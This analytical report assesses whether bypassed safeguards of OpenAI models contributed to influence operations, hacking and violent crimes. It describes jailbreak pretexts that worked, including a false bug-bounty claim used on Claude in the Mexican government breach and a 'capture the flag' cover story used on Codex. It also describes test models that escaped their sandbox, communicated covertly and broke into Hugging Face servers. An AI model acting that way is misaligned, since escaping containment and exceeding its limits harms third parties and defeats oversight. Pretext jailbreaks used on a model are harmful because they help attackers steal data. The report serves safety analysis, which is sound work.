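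In May 2026, during protests in Bolivia, the group released a recording of a supposed water company employee who said that the government was about to declare an emergency and cut off water to La Paz. The government had to deny it. *OpenAI says Iran, Russia used AI journalists, think tanks* (Johnson, 2026) also describes a fake recording in which Ukraine's consul in Ecuador seemed to insult Ecuadorians. In Peru, the operators said they had posed as education officials and emailed schools, telling them to hold events about Ukraine that mentioned Stepan Bandera, a Ukrainian nationalist whom many Poles regard as a criminal. Matching stories appeared in the Peruvian and Polish press, some with a reaction from a Polish member of the European Parliament.

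OpenAI rated this operation Category 5, the first it has disrupted at that level since it began reporting, according to Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI Bans Russian and Iranian ChatGPT Accounts Behind "False Front" Influence Operations* (2026). OpenAI rated the Iranian operation Category 4. That operation used seven invented journalists to place nearly 100 articles in about a dozen small and medium-sized outlets, one of which had almost 2 million Facebook followers. ChatGPT polished the articles and drafted the emails to editors. The same operators also posted batches of social media comments, which drew little attention and were rated Category 2.

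The rise from 2 to 5 in two and a half years isn't good evidence that AI is making propaganda more effective. The successful operations got their material into real news outlets, which propagandists did long before ChatGPT. The Russians mostly used ChatGPT to write reports to their superior, and Bot Mutiny notes that in most cases OpenAI did not see them using it to make campaign content. OpenAI described both operations as closely resembling those from before AI, with AI making some of the work easier. That help may have mattered a lot to the Iranians, since an editor is more likely to accept an article in fluent English, but they could also have paid a human translator.

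None of these operations is known to have caused death, injury or large financial loss. The false recording about the water supply could have made a tense situation violent, but OpenAI has not documented that it did. OpenAI also has not documented a campaign that changed an election, which would be serious even if nobody got hurt.

### What refusals and bans achieved

One case comes close to answering the fourth question of the four-part test, whether the harm would have happened anyway. In mid-October 2025, a user linked to Chinese law enforcement asked ChatGPT to help plan a campaign against Sanae Takaichi, who became Japan's prime minister soon afterwards. The plan included negative comments from fake accounts and complaints to politicians from people posing as foreign residents. ChatGPT refused. At the end of the month, the same user asked ChatGPT to polish a status report on what was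 clearly the same campaign, which had apparently gone ahead without ChatGPT's help.

OpenAI traced one of the hashtags from the status report to several platforms and found memes there about Takaichi's alleged far-right connections. It doesn't think its models were used to make them. The user's other reports described teams that ran Chinese open-weight models on their own machines, with 300 operators in a single province. Teams with that much staff and software would have gained very little from a jailbroken ChatGPT.

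The campaign had little effect. None of the videos OpenAI found had more than four views, and the most popular meme on the art site Pixiv had 108 views. By the user's own count, the unit had at one point made over 50,000 posts on Western platforms, and fewer than 150 of them got more than 300 shares or comments.

The user also described operators spreading a fake obituary and pictures of a gravestone for Jie Lijian, a living dissident, and posing as US immigration officials to frighten another dissident. In 2023, Voice of America's Chinese service reported on the false claim that Jie had died, which supports at least that part of the story. Some dissidents reportedly posted less or gave up entirely. If this is true, it is probably the most serious harm to individuals in any of the influence cases. But OpenAI connects ChatGPT only to the reports about the harassment, not to the harassment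 itself.

In OpenAI's June 2026 report, ChatGPT also refused one group's request to write personal attacks on Li Ying, a Chinese dissident known online as Teacher Li. The other group asked for a design for a system to monitor people's posts and got about 500 words of general advice on storing data, with nothing on how to collect it. That group did get comments that repeated anti-Jewish tropes. OpenAI doesn't explain how, so here too outsiders can't tell whether the group used a jailbreak, made a harmless-looking request or asked openly and ChatGPT failed to refuse.

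Bans seem to slow users down without stopping them. A Chinese network that attacked the Philippine president kept posting on X after OpenAI had banned its ChatGPT accounts, and OpenAI says that scam centers very often try to start again. Exposure may hurt these users more than losing their accounts. A propagandist who pastes a status report into ChatGPT gives it to a company that may read and publish it, which is how the Takaichi campaign came to light. Careful operators have good reason to use a model on their own computers, so OpenAI probably catches more of the careless ones.

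### How far to trust OpenAI's account

OpenAI decides which cases to publish. Its October 2025 count of 40 networks includes only those it had both disrupted and reported, and it describes its chapter on Chinese government users as a selection. So nobody outside the company can work out what share of abuse involves jailbreaks. Publishing a case in which a jailbreak led to a disaster would embarrass OpenAI and might help the victims sue.

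The reports also depend on how OpenAI finds abusers. OpenAI says its investigators look for patterns of behavior rather than single exchanges. This works well for finding a scam center or a propaganda team, which makes similar requests over many weeks, but it would work less well for finding someone who uses a jailbreak once, gets an answer and leaves. The reports would miss most of these people, however many there are, even if OpenAI published everything it found.

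Google has been more open about jailbreak attempts on Gemini, its rival to ChatGPT. In January 2025 it reported that some malicious users had copied jailbreak prompts from the internet and changed the last line to ask for something like malware, but these attempts failed. In November 2025 it described a successful attempt. Gemini had refused to help a user linked to China find weaknesses in a system, but it gave useful information after the user claimed to be taking part in a capture-the-flag contest, a legal hacking game. The user later gave the same excuse when asking for help with phishing and hacking tools. Google didn't identify any victims.

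Someone has very likely tried this trick on ChatGPT, since it takes one sentence and hackers often use several models. OpenAI's silence about jailbreaks is weak evidence that they didn't happen. It is somewhat better evidence that they weren't central to the large operations, because OpenAI describes the methods of those operations at length.

Microsoft, which sells access to OpenAI's models, worked with OpenAI on the first public report in February 2024. They described five hacking groups linked to China, Iran, North Korea and Russia that had used the models mostly for research, translation and coding help. Microsoft said it had found no significant attacks that used the models it was monitoring. Microsoft's best-known case of people bypassing safeguards came later and involved fake sexual images rather than hacking or propaganda.

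OpenAI also has a stake in how its cases look. Its June 2026 report is the most awkward example, since it accuses covert Chinese accounts of stirring up opposition to data centers, which OpenAI needs, and of spreading false claims about OpenAI. The report does say that the public debate about data centers is legitimate and that the operation doesn't appear to have shifted opinion. The company benefits if its models seem to give criminals little help, but its investigators have more to show for their work if the people they catch seem dangerous.

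Operators exaggerate too. The Russians behind the Social Research Center took credit for events they had nothing to do with, and Bot Mutiny quotes OpenAI's warning that their claims of impact "cannot be taken at face value". Scammers reporting to a boss have the same motive to inflate their takings. OpenAI usually includes a warning when it repeats such figures, but the warning isn't always next to the figure. Its February 2026 report introduces the dating scam as "likely defrauding hundreds of victims a month", but doesn't explain until two pages later that the evidence comes mainly from the scammers.

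Outsiders have sometimes corrected OpenAI's findings. In October 2024 OpenAI put a Russian operation called "Stop News" in Category 3, largely because British websites seemed to have agreed to carry its material. VIGINUM, the French agency that tracks foreign online interference, and other researchers later showed that the agreements were probably fictional. The operators had exploited technical flaws to add their content without the sites' knowledge. A year later OpenAI lowered the rating to Category 2.

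More often, outside evidence confirms that an operation existed but not what ChatGPT did for it, as with the FBI's warning, the Bolivian government's denial and the complaints of the misused academics. Matching text is stronger evidence, because a post on X that repeats a ChatGPT reply word for word shows that someone used the output, though only OpenAI can see the original reply. On the grading used here, ChatGPT's part in these cases is documented, the losses are mostly alleged, and no jailbreak is alleged.

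The eighteen case studies also leave out some important cases that became public in other ways, such as hackers' use of AI models to break into Mexican government systems.

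## Did bypassed OpenAI models help hackers break into real systems?

The best candidate is a break-in at the Mexican government that began in late December 2025. An unknown hacker jailbroke Anthropic's Claude, used it to get into official networks and copied millions of records. The hacker also used OpenAI's GPT-4.1 for a smaller part of the work, but may not have bypassed any of its safeguards.

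### Two models in the Mexican breach

The attack became public in February 2026 with Gambit Security's *Prevention has lost its edge. Resilience is the winning play* (2026). Gambit, an Israeli startup, had found the hacker's conversations with Claude exposed on the internet. It counted nine federal, state and city bodies as victims. SOCRadar's *Claude Code & ChatGPT Used to Steal Millions of Records* (2026), which summarizes Gambit's later technical report, reports that the stolen data included 195 million taxpayer records, about 220 million records from Mexico City's civil registry, 15.5 million vehicle records and records on 17,000 victims of domestic violence in the state of Jalisco.

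The "195 million identities" in Gambit's announcement must include companies, dead taxpayers or duplicates, because Mexico has only about 130 million inhabitants.

The hacker first told Claude that the work was part of a bug bounty, a program in which an organization pays outsiders to find its security flaws. According to Bloomberg's *Hacker Used Anthropic’s Claude to Steal Mexican Data Trove* (2026), Claude objected when told to delete logs, because honest testers have no reason to hide their work. The hacker then stopped arguing and gave Claude a long set of written instructions, which Claude followed. Claude ran its first commands on a government server about 40 minutes after its first refusal.

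Claude then generated about 75% of the remote commands in the campaign. The hacker's 1,088 prompts led to 5,317 commands. Claude still refused some requests, and Hackread's *Hacker Used Claude Code, GPT-4.1 to Exfiltrate Hundreds of Millions* reports that the hacker rephrased them. An Anthropic representative confirmed the jailbreak to Bloomberg, so it counts as established under this report's grading.

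The hacker used GPT-4.1, through OpenAI's API, to analyze technical data from the tax authority's servers. A large program collected the data, such as settings, running software, passwords and access keys, and sent it to GPT-4.1, which turned it into 2,597 reports on 305 servers. The hacker then gave the reports to Claude, according to Live Science's *Hackers used AI to steal hundreds of millions*.

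Claude had also written the program that collected the data, according to *AI in the Breach* by Dragos, an industrial security company that helped Gambit with the investigation. GPT-4.1's part in the attack therefore depended on a jailbreak of another company's model.

### What did GPT-4.1 refuse?

OpenAI's statement to Bloomberg seems to contradict Gambit's findings. The company said it had identified attempts by the hacker to use its models in ways its policies forbid, that its tools had refused, and that it had banned the hacker's accounts. But Gambit says it recovered 2,597 reports that an OpenAI model wrote for the same hacker.

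Both accounts can be true, because OpenAI was speaking only of the attempts it had identified as violations. It also made the statement about six weeks before Gambit published its technical report. A request to summarize a server's settings looks like ordinary system administration. If OpenAI's monitoring never flagged those requests, the company could truthfully say that its models had refused every violation it knew about. The models' refusals would then not be at fault, but the monitoring would have missed a long stream of stolen government passwords.

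GPT-4.1 may also have answered questions it should have refused. According to Bloomberg, the hacker asked ChatGPT how to move between machines on a network, which passwords would open which systems, and how likely the operation was to be detected. Gambit's chief strategy officer, Curtis Simpson, described the reports as ready-made plans for what the hacker should attack next. An administrator summarizing his own servers wouldn't need such a plan, but a security tester might, so whether the model should have refused depends on what the hacker said the work was for. If the hacker falsely claimed to be an authorized tester, this would be a jailbreak rather than a simple failure to refuse.

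The instructions sent to GPT-4.1 with the data would settle whether the hacker bypassed its safeguards, but Bloomberg, Dragos and SOCRadar don't quote them. Hackread writes that the hacker manipulated both OpenAI's and Anthropic's models, but all of its examples are of Claude.

GPT-4.1 had a reputation for being easy to misuse. CyberScoop reported that in a test by SplxAI, a company that attacks AI models to find their weaknesses, GPT-4.1 was three times as likely as the older GPT-4o to go off topic and allow deliberate misuse. However, SplxAI was testing whether users could make a financial advice chatbot break its developer's rules. The Mexican hacker used the API and was in effect the developer, so there were no such rules to break.

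On the first question of the four-part test, the hacker most likely got most of the reports through gray-zone requests. A bypass of GPT-4.1 is possible, but nobody has documented one.

### Did the theft really happen?

Several of the supposed victims deny they were breached. Mexico's tax authority told Bloomberg it had checked its access logs and found no evidence of a breach. The national electoral institute said it had not identified any unauthorized access in recent months, and Jalisco said only federal networks were affected. The water utility in Monterrey said it had detected no intrusions in the second half of 2025, which doesn't conflict with the researchers' account because Dragos dates the break-in there to January 2026.

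Gambit had commercial reasons to make the attack sound dramatic. It published its findings on the day it announced $61 million in funding, and its post is also a sales pitch for "resilience", the ability to recover quickly from an attack. Gambit claims in the post that no amount of spending on prevention would have made the breach impossible. But Hackread reports that Gambit's own researchers thought basic steps, such as updating old software and dividing up networks, could have stopped the hacker.

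Some of Gambit's details also changed. The February post mentions 295 civil records, which is hard to reconcile with the 220 million in the later report and may be a typing error. The post also blames a small group, while Hackread and SOCRadar describe a single hacker.

Outside evidence nevertheless supports the core of the story. Oasis Security's *Uncovering Claude-Assisted Attacks on Mexico* (2026) describes files from a server that the attacker controlled, including the Spanish conversations with Claude, database extracts containing personal information, and files that appeared to come from the tax authority. Oasis put the stolen data at about 150 gigabytes, as Gambit had. Like Gambit, Oasis sells security services, and its list of targets doesn't name Jalisco or the electoral institute. But an agency's failure to find a breach in its logs is weak evidence that none occurred, because the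 hacker was deleting logs. The theft counts as documented, though there is more doubt about some of the nine victims than others.

It's less clear what happened to the data. The hacker built a system for forging tax certificates from real taxpayers' details, and seems to have been looking for as many government employees' identities as possible. None of these accounts identifies a person who lost money or came to harm as a result. A data breach on this scale still counts as serious harm under the four-part test, and victims may not find out for years that a loan taken out in their name is connected to the stolen data.

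### Would the hacker have succeeded without GPT-4.1?

The hacker could have broken into some of these systems without any AI. Cybersecurity Dive (2026) reports that Gambit found several of the victims were hacked manually. Dragos found no new techniques in the roughly 350 files it examined, most of them AI-written scripts. It concluded that AI had mainly saved time, cutting tool-building from days or weeks to hours.

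The hacker who attacked the Monterrey water utility had shown no real knowledge of industrial equipment, but Claude, while exploring the utility's office network, recognized a server that connected to the systems running the water supply and identified it as a valuable target. Claude then read the manufacturer's documentation, drew up a list of likely passwords and tried them. None worked, and Dragos saw no sign that the hacker ever reached the control systems. SOCRadar attributes the failure to the utility's relatively well-maintained software and passwords.

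GPT-4.1 contributed speed. If a person needed half an hour to write each report, all 2,597 would take about 1,300 hours, or eight months of full-time work. A human hacker would instead have looked for the few servers that mattered and ignored the rest, perhaps missing some good targets.

But the fair comparison is with the hacker's other tools, and the most obvious one was Claude, which was already running commands on the same networks. An open-weight model could probably have summarized the servers as well. So GPT-4.1 gave this hacker little uplift that wasn't available elsewhere, even if AI as a whole gave a great deal. (This way of reckoning is a little too kind to AI companies. When several models can do the same job, each company can say that its own made no difference.)

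The bans may not have stopped the people responsible either. Unit 42, the research arm of the security company Palo Alto Networks, connected the same campaign to an attack on a Mexican transport organization in April 2026, and found that the attackers' servers were still running in June. Its list of addresses includes the server Oasis had examined. The attackers had also set up a chat program that can connect to many models. Unit 42 inferred from this program and the attackers' trial-and-error scripts that they were still using AI, but it couldn't tell from that evidence which model they had turned to.

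OpenAI's products also had the smaller role in another hacking campaign in 2026, which compromised at least 14 companies. VPN Central's *Hackers Used Claude and Codex Agents in Real-World Exploitation* reports that Claude did most of the work, while Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, helped with research, reviewing reports and sorting through machines. Two campaigns are too few to show that OpenAI's models are harder to jailbreak, and the hackers may have preferred Claude for programming.

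### Cases that reached the police

Criminal cases could in principle settle questions that security companies can't, since police can seize a suspect's computer and read the whole conversation. The cases so far involve people much less skilled than the Mexican hacker.

| Case | Accusation | Outcome | What AI did | Refusal evaded? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Man in Kawasaki, Japan | Creating a computer virus | Convicted in October 2024 | Supplied code and information | Yes, reportedly by rephrasing |
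| Three Japanese teenagers | Illegal access and computer fraud | Arrested, announced in February 2025 | Made their program more efficient | None reported |
| Man in Sydney, Australia | Four counts of accessing restricted data | Pleaded not guilty | Allegedly wrote download scripts | None reported |

The Kawasaki case is the only one of the three with a reported jailbreak. Ryuki Hayashi, who was 25 and unemployed, wanted to make ransomware, which locks a victim's files until the victim pays. Protos' *Japanese man sentenced to 3 years after creating crypto ransomware with AI* reports that he got past the models' safety limits by repeatedly rephrasing his prompts, and that he said he had the code in under six hours. He did this in March 2023, four months after ChatGPT's release.

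Dissent (2024) reports in *In legal first, Japan convicts man of abusing AI to generate ransomware* that the Tokyo District Court sentenced Hayashi to three years in prison, suspended for four years. Prosecutors had asked for four years in prison.

The virus doesn't seem to have harmed anyone. La Nación's *Arrestan en Tokio a un hombre acusado de crear un virus informático* (2024) reports that Japanese police didn't believe the man accused of creating it had ever used it. He might have done so if police hadn't first arrested him for a fraud involving SIM cards, according to *日本首例!日媒:25岁男子利用AI制造计算机病毒,被判刑* (潘, 2024), a Chinese summary of the Japanese press coverage.

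Hayashi's case is still useful for judging how much AI adds to an attacker's abilities. He said he had no professional IT skills and couldn't have made the virus without AI. He apparently needed the jailbreak, unlike the Russian-speaking malware developer in OpenAI's reports, who knew enough to ask for harmless-looking pieces of code. But defendants have a reason to play down their abilities, and because Hayashi never released the virus, nobody learned how well it would have worked on a real victim.

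It isn't clear that ChatGPT was involved. The Japan News' *Japanese arrested for creating virus using generative AI systems* (2024) says that the arrested man combined answers from several AI systems, but doesn't identify any of them as ChatGPT. The case is good evidence that a beginner could jailbreak some chatbot in 2023 and obtain malware, but poor evidence about OpenAI's safeguards.

The three teenagers did make money. A 2025 update to Trend Micro's *生成AIでランサムウェアを作成した容疑者の摘発事例を考察* (2024) reports that they allegedly used a program they had written to log in to a large mobile carrier's system, take out phone contracts and resell the lines. Other reports named the carrier as Rakuten Mobile and the chatbot as ChatGPT. Police suspected them of using AI to make the work more efficient and the program faster.

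Japanese police have also accused a teenager of using ChatGPT in an attack on an internet-café chain. Outsiders can't tell whether any of these teenagers jailbroke ChatGPT without seeing what they typed. Those conversations may never become public, because Japanese family courts hear juvenile cases in private.

The Sydney case may reveal more, because prosecutors want to use the defendant's ChatGPT conversations as evidence. They accuse him of downloading almost 9,000 documents from a New South Wales court registry in early 2025, including details of children and court orders protecting people from violence. AAP's *Smartphone ban for alleged hacker after massive breach* reports that the downloads came through a registered account, which the authorities blocked on March 20. The person responsible therefore already had access, and ChatGPT's alleged contribution was a script for downloading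 documents in bulk.

Researchers, journalists and shopping websites use scripts like that every day. Information Age's *Sydney man allegedly used ChatGPT in court data breach* mentions no refusal and no attempt to get around one. Even if the prosecution proves everything it alleges, the request for the script would most likely count as gray-zone.

According to the prosecution, the man also asked ChatGPT for legal advice and for "coaching" on what to tell the police. His lawyer said he had asked whether what was done was unauthorized or a crime. The defense suggested it might not dispute some of the conduct, and that prosecutors must prove he knew he had no permission. The chats could therefore matter more as evidence of what he knew than of what ChatGPT did for him. After a three-day hearing, the judge adjourned the case for two weeks.

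### Zerofot and the "authorized" exercise

The clearest report of hackers lying to an OpenAI model and then stealing something comes from another Gambit investigation. Help Net Security's *Attackers turn to AI for help identifying files worth stealing* describes an operation called Zerofot, which searched the internet for files people had left exposed by mistake. Its main tool looked through those files for passwords and access keys, then tested whether they worked.

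The operator built the tool with Codex and Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent. The operator told Codex the work was for an authorized "capture the flag" exercise so that the model wouldn't refuse. A hacker had used the same excuse on Google's Gemini.

Between April 5 and May 23, 2026, Zerofot collected 2,975 working keys and passwords, about 60 a day, from 1,742 machines. Some gave access to accounts with Amazon's cloud service, GitHub, Google Gemini, Anthropic and OpenAI.

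The case does better on the four-part test than the Mexican breach, at least as a case about OpenAI:

- **Bypass:** Probably, since the operator lied about the purpose. But Help Net Security doesn't report an earlier refusal, so Codex might have written the tool without the lie. Companies do pay for software that finds their own exposed passwords.
- **Use:** Yes. The tool ran for weeks and collected real credentials.
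- **Serious harm:** Uncertain. Stealing thousands of working keys is a crime and can lead to large losses, but the report doesn't say what the operator did with them. The files were also already open to anyone who looked.
- **Would it have happened anyway:** Quite likely. Criminals were scanning the internet for exposed passwords long before AI could write code, and the operator had Claude Code as well.

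Allowing for those doubts, Zerofot is a documented case of a probable jailbreak that contributed to real thefts. It doesn't show that an OpenAI jailbreak caused serious harm, mostly because the evidence doesn't cover what happened after the keys were stolen. A victim who later found a large cloud computing bill on their account would have no way of knowing that Codex had helped write the program that found their password.

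### Jailbreaks for sale

Some criminals rent access to a model that will answer anything instead of writing their own jailbreaks. Trend Micro reports that a dark web marketplace opened a section called "Dark AI" and that criminals developed their own chatbots, such as WormGPT.

The main academic study of this trade is *Malla* (2024), by Zilong Lin, Jian Cui, Xiaojing Liao and XiaoFeng Wang. They examined 212 malicious services built on language models and identified eight underlying models, some of them OpenAI's. Some services ran a model with few or no refusals, while others passed customers' requests to an ordinary commercial model along with a jailbreak prompt. The researchers recovered 182 prompts that got around the protections of commercial models.

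A service of the second kind could let many people use a jailbreak they couldn't have written themselves. A customer would only have had to pay, instead of spending hours rephrasing prompts as Hayashi did. This wider access could matter more than the number of jailbreaks in circulation, because beginners have the most to gain from a model that doesn't refuse.

It also makes the business fragile, because all the customers' requests go through the seller's accounts. OpenAI can cut off everyone at once by banning those accounts or fixing the jailbreak. A seller with an open-weight model has neither problem, and as those models improve, customers have less reason to pay for a jailbroken ChatGPT.

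The study is strong evidence that people sold jailbroken access to OpenAI's models, but it can't show how much harm the buyers did. That would require tracing phishing emails or malware from the service to victims. Sellers also have an incentive to exaggerate what their products can do, and their customers can't easily complain to the police.

### The break-in at Hugging Face

In July 2026, OpenAI's models carried out a more sophisticated attack than any of these without being jailbroken. Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026) reported on July 16 that an autonomous AI system had broken into part of the company's infrastructure. Hugging Face didn't yet know which model was responsible, but thought it might be a jailbroken commercial model or an open-weight one. Five days later, OpenAI announced that its own models had carried out the attack during an internal test.

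The test, called ExploitGym, measures how well a model can exploit software flaws. OpenAI had reduced the models' tendency to refuse hacking tasks and switched off the classifiers it uses with the public. It had also tried to isolate the models from the internet. The models could install software only through an internal server, but they found an unknown flaw in that server and used it to reach the internet.

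According to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), many copies of the models were working on separate tasks and weren't supposed to communicate. They used the internal server as a message board to post discoveries and requests for help. Some tasks may have had no solution, and OpenAI's models had never solved 198 of the 898. Those 198 accounted for 93% of the tasks discussed on the board during the incident.

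The models searched for the answers and targeted Hugging Face as a possible source. They found access keys that Hugging Face users had accidentally made public, and used them with more previously unknown flaws to run commands on dozens of the company's servers.

Most of the models involved already had the answer. After reading about the test online, they predicted that the grader would also check how they had found the answer. OpenAI's version of the grader did not check this, so the break-in did not improve their scores.

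The damage from the incident, which OpenAI called a "warning shot", was limited. The models obtained some private data and several of Hugging Face's credentials, but the company found no evidence of tampering with the public models and datasets that its users download. It had to rebuild parts of its systems, replace credentials and bring in outside investigators, and it reported the matter to the police.

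This was a serious intrusion, as both companies agree. However, it fails the first part of the four-part test because, according to OpenAI, no human directed the models to take these actions. The models did defeat the barriers meant to contain them during testing, but a jailbreak is something a person does to get a model's help.

The incident gives some idea of what a successful jailbreak could make available. One of the models was GPT-5.6 Sol, which the public could already use with its safeguards in place. A model that OpenAI never meant to release led the attack, but Sol reproduced one of the exploits and copied private test data from Hugging Face into a public dataset. An ordinary criminal who jailbroke Sol wouldn't have had the enormous computing power available in the test, or several models building on one another's work. Still, Sol did far more in this attack than GPT-4.1 did when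 it summarized servers for the Mexican hacker, and the two models were released only about 15 months apart.

When Hugging Face's staff tried to analyze the attack with leading commercial models, the models' safeguards blocked the requests because the logs were full of real attack commands. The staff switched to GLM-5.2, an open-weight model that attackers can also download, and finished in hours what they said would usually take days.

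## Did bypassing ChatGPT's safeguards contribute to violent crimes?

Conversations with ChatGPT came to light after at least six well-known cases of violence, arson or robbery between January 2025 and February 2026. Nobody has documented a jailbreak that helped with any of these crimes. Where the conversations are public, the suspects mostly asked plain questions and ChatGPT mostly answered them. People have argued over whether ChatGPT should have answered and whether OpenAI should have called the police.

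| Case | What the user raised | ChatGPT's response | Bypass reported? | Legal status |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Las Vegas explosion, January 2025 | Explosives, ammunition | Public information with warnings, according to OpenAI | No | Attacker dead |
| Palisades fire, January 2025 | Pictures of a burning city, blame for a fire | Objected to some pictures, answered the question | None that helped start the fire | Convicted in November 2026, sentencing in March 2027 |
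| Florida State University shooting, April 2025 | Guns, crowds, public reaction to a shooting | Answered | No | Victims and the state have sued OpenAI |
| Connecticut killing, August 2025 | Fears about his mother | Agreed with them, according to her estate | No | Attacker dead, estate has sued OpenAI |
| Tumbler Ridge shooting, February 2026 | Gun violence | Not public | A second account after a ban | Attacker dead, 37 claims and a suit by the province |
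| Omaha bank robbery, February 2026 | Police response times, gun and ammunition | Not reported | No | 121 months in prison |

### Plain questions

On January 1, 2025, Matthew Livelsberger, a soldier in the US Army's Special Forces, shot himself in a rented Tesla Cybertruck outside the Trump hotel in Las Vegas, just before the truck exploded. Seven people had minor injuries. Las Vegas police found that he had asked ChatGPT about explosives, ammunition and the law on buying some of the materials. Sheriff Kevin McMahill said it was the first case he knew of in the United States of someone using ChatGPT to help build an explosive device like this one.

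OpenAI said ChatGPT had given him information already available on the internet and had warned him against harmful or illegal activities. The police described direct questions, with no role-play script or cover story. Most of the questions look like gray-zone requests, since people also ask about ammunition and fireworks for lawful reasons.

ChatGPT's answers probably added little to what Livelsberger already knew, though they may have saved him some searching. His army career had given him far more experience with weapons than most people have, and a shop assistant could have told him much of the rest. Because he died, no criminal trial will examine more closely whether the answers helped him.

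The shooting at Florida State University is a harder case for OpenAI. On April 17, 2025, a gunman killed two people and injured six on the Tallahassee campus, and prosecutors charged Phoenix Ikner, a student there, with murder. According to chat logs from the criminal case, ChatGPT had answered Ikner's questions about how the country would react to a shooting at the university, when the student union was busiest, and how to operate a gun. OpenAI again said the answers were factual and widely available, and that ChatGPT had not encouraged anything illegal.

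The published logs contain no sign of a jailbreak. ChatGPT's answers gave the gunman, a student at the university, almost no information he couldn't have found himself, because he could see when the student union was crowded and a gun's manual explains how the gun works.

Florida's attorney general, James Uthmeier, still holds OpenAI responsible. He investigated the company, expanded the investigation to possible criminal charges, and sued on June 1, 2026, according to WFSU's *Florida's Attorney General wants to stop OpenAI development* (2026). On September 28 he requested an emergency order. It would stop the company from developing new models until it adds more safety measures, according to Kveglis's *Florida attorney general asks judge to halt new OpenAI model development* (2026). This remedy fits the complaint poorly because the answers at issue came from a model that was already public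 in April 2025.

Victims have sued too. *FSU shooting survivor sues OpenAI, claims ChatGPT helped plan fatal campus attack* (Sutton, 2026) reports that Reese Gourley, who survived the shooting, sued OpenAI and more than a dozen affiliated companies in federal court in August 2026. In another federal case, a woman alleges that ChatGPT encouraged the attack. Law360's *OpenAI Says ChatGPT Not Liable For FSU Shooter's Crimes* reports that OpenAI has asked the court to dismiss her suit, arguing that it could not have known what the gunman planned and had no duty to give a warning that could have prevented the shooting.

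### Should ChatGPT have answered?

OpenAI's defense that the information was public is a good answer to the claim that ChatGPT made the attacks possible. It is a weaker answer to prosecutors and families, who mostly argue that giving such answers was itself a failure. Suppose a stranger asked a campus guide how people would react to a shooting there, then when the building was fullest, then how a gun worked. Most people would think a guide who answered all three questions had behaved terribly, even though none of the answers was secret. A decent guide would have stopped answering and told someone.

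Unlike a search engine, ChatGPT can take account of earlier questions in the same conversation. But OpenAI can reasonably reply that hunters ask how guns work, students ask when the cafeteria is busy, and people discuss mass shootings whenever one is in the news. Such questions are much less alarming when they are days apart, or mixed in with hundreds of messages about homework, than when they appear side by side in a lawsuit. Readers can't tell from a few quoted lines whether ChatGPT should have noticed a warning sign, because that depends on how close together the questions came and what else the user had said.

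It is also unclear what a refusal would have achieved. Someone determined to attack a building can go and look at it instead of asking ChatGPT. A wavering person might stop and think after a refusal, or might only learn to word the next question more carefully. The plaintiffs' argument that a person should have stepped in is stronger, because a refusal doesn't involve anyone else who could stop the attacker, whereas a call to the police might.

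These allegations concern missing refusals rather than jailbreaks. The plaintiffs in the Florida State case say OpenAI set the wrong limits on what ChatGPT would answer or failed to enforce them. If they are right, that arguably reflects worse on OpenAI than a jailbreak would, because the safeguards failed without anyone attacking them. The solution would also be different, since patching a known jailbreak does nothing about questions that ChatGPT answers without one.

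OpenAI's public defense in the Las Vegas and Florida State cases is fairly good evidence that nobody jailbroke ChatGPT in either one. The company has said that the information was available elsewhere, not that someone tricked its model. A jailbreak would shift some of the blame to the attacker, so plaintiffs have little reason to mention one, but OpenAI has a strong reason to, and it can read the full conversations. It may, however, be holding some arguments back for court.

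The defense that ChatGPT only provided public information doesn't work when the complaint is that it encouraged someone. In August 2025, Stein-Erik Soelberg killed his mother, Suzanne Adams, and then himself in Connecticut. Her estate alleges in a lawsuit against OpenAI that ChatGPT had spent months agreeing with his delusions, including the belief that she was part of a plot against him. No website would have responded to him that way. But ChatGPT could have been too agreeable to a man who was ill, as the estate alleges, without being jailbroken. How much the conversations contributed to the killing is still only alleged.

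### Tumbler Ridge and the call that OpenAI didn't make

On February 10, 2026, 18-year-old Jesse Van Rootselaar killed her mother and brother at their home in Tumbler Ridge, British Columbia. She then killed five students and an educational assistant at the local secondary school before shooting herself (Chiang, 2026, *OpenAI faces 30 new lawsuits from witnesses to mass shooting*).

OpenAI's safety team had flagged her conversations about gun violence in June 2025, eight months earlier. The company banned her account but did not tell the police. It later explained that it had seen no sign of credible or imminent planning. Its chief executive, Sam Altman, apologized to the town in April 2026 for not alerting the police. The plaintiffs and OpenAI agree that the company flagged the account and didn't call the police.

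The plaintiffs suing over the Tumbler Ridge school shooting disagree about why OpenAI didn't contact the police. British Columbia sued OpenAI and Sam Altman in San Francisco on September 21. Citing whistleblowers who spoke to the Wall Street Journal, the province alleges that safety staff recommended contacting the police and that Altman and other leaders overruled them, according to Bot Mutiny's *British Columbia Sues OpenAI and Sam Altman Over Tumbler Ridge School Shooting* (2026), which draws on reporting by the Guardian. In one of the victims' lawsuits, the plaintiffs instead blame the global affairs team under Chris Lehane. One News Page's *OpenAI Sued by Tumbler Ridge Shooting Victims* (2026) also reports that the victims allege ChatGPT induced the attack, and that OpenAI denies the claims.

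Families had filed seven lawsuits before September 2, when teachers, students and a principal who had been at the school filed 30 more. The province wants money for a replacement school, mental health care and other costs. It also wants a court order that would change how OpenAI handles conversations that could lead to violence.

It is still impossible to say what ChatGPT contributed. In *OpenAI refused to share Tumbler Ridge shooter's chat history*, Weichel (2026) reports that British Columbia's attorney general, Niki Sharma, says OpenAI refused to give the province the chat history. Van Rootselaar may have asked for practical help and got it, asked for it and been refused, or written violent stories that had no practical use. Each possibility would lead to a different conclusion about the safeguards. If the lawsuits go far enough, the plaintiffs' lawyers should see the conversations, even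 if the public doesn't.

After the attack, OpenAI told the Canadian government that Van Rootselaar had opened a second account, which it had not detected. Getting around the ban this way is the clearest bypass of a safeguard in any of these cases, but it wasn't a jailbreak, because she only had to sign up again. Nobody outside OpenAI knows whether she used the second account for anything connected with the attack. If OpenAI had blocked it, she could have turned to another company's chatbot or an open-weight model.

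A report from OpenAI to the police about the violent conversations might have led officers to act differently and saved eight people, or it might have changed nothing. Officers already knew the family. After the attack, the police said they had visited the home several times over concerns about Van Rootselaar's mental health, and had once taken guns away and later returned them.

### What a chat log can prove

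Police search a suspect's phone to find out what the person was thinking. Chat logs are useful for this because people ask chatbots things they wouldn't ask a friend, in full sentences, and each message is timestamped. But the questions come from the user, so a question about a robbery can show that he was thinking about it before ChatGPT replied.

Showing that ChatGPT contributed to a crime requires evidence that its reply changed what the user did, for example that a robber chose a different hour after reading it. No public account of these cases describes such a change. The Florida State case comes closest, since the shooting began shortly before noon and the chat logs include a question about when the student union was busiest. But any student would expect a crowd at lunchtime, so the timing is only weak evidence that the idea came from ChatGPT.

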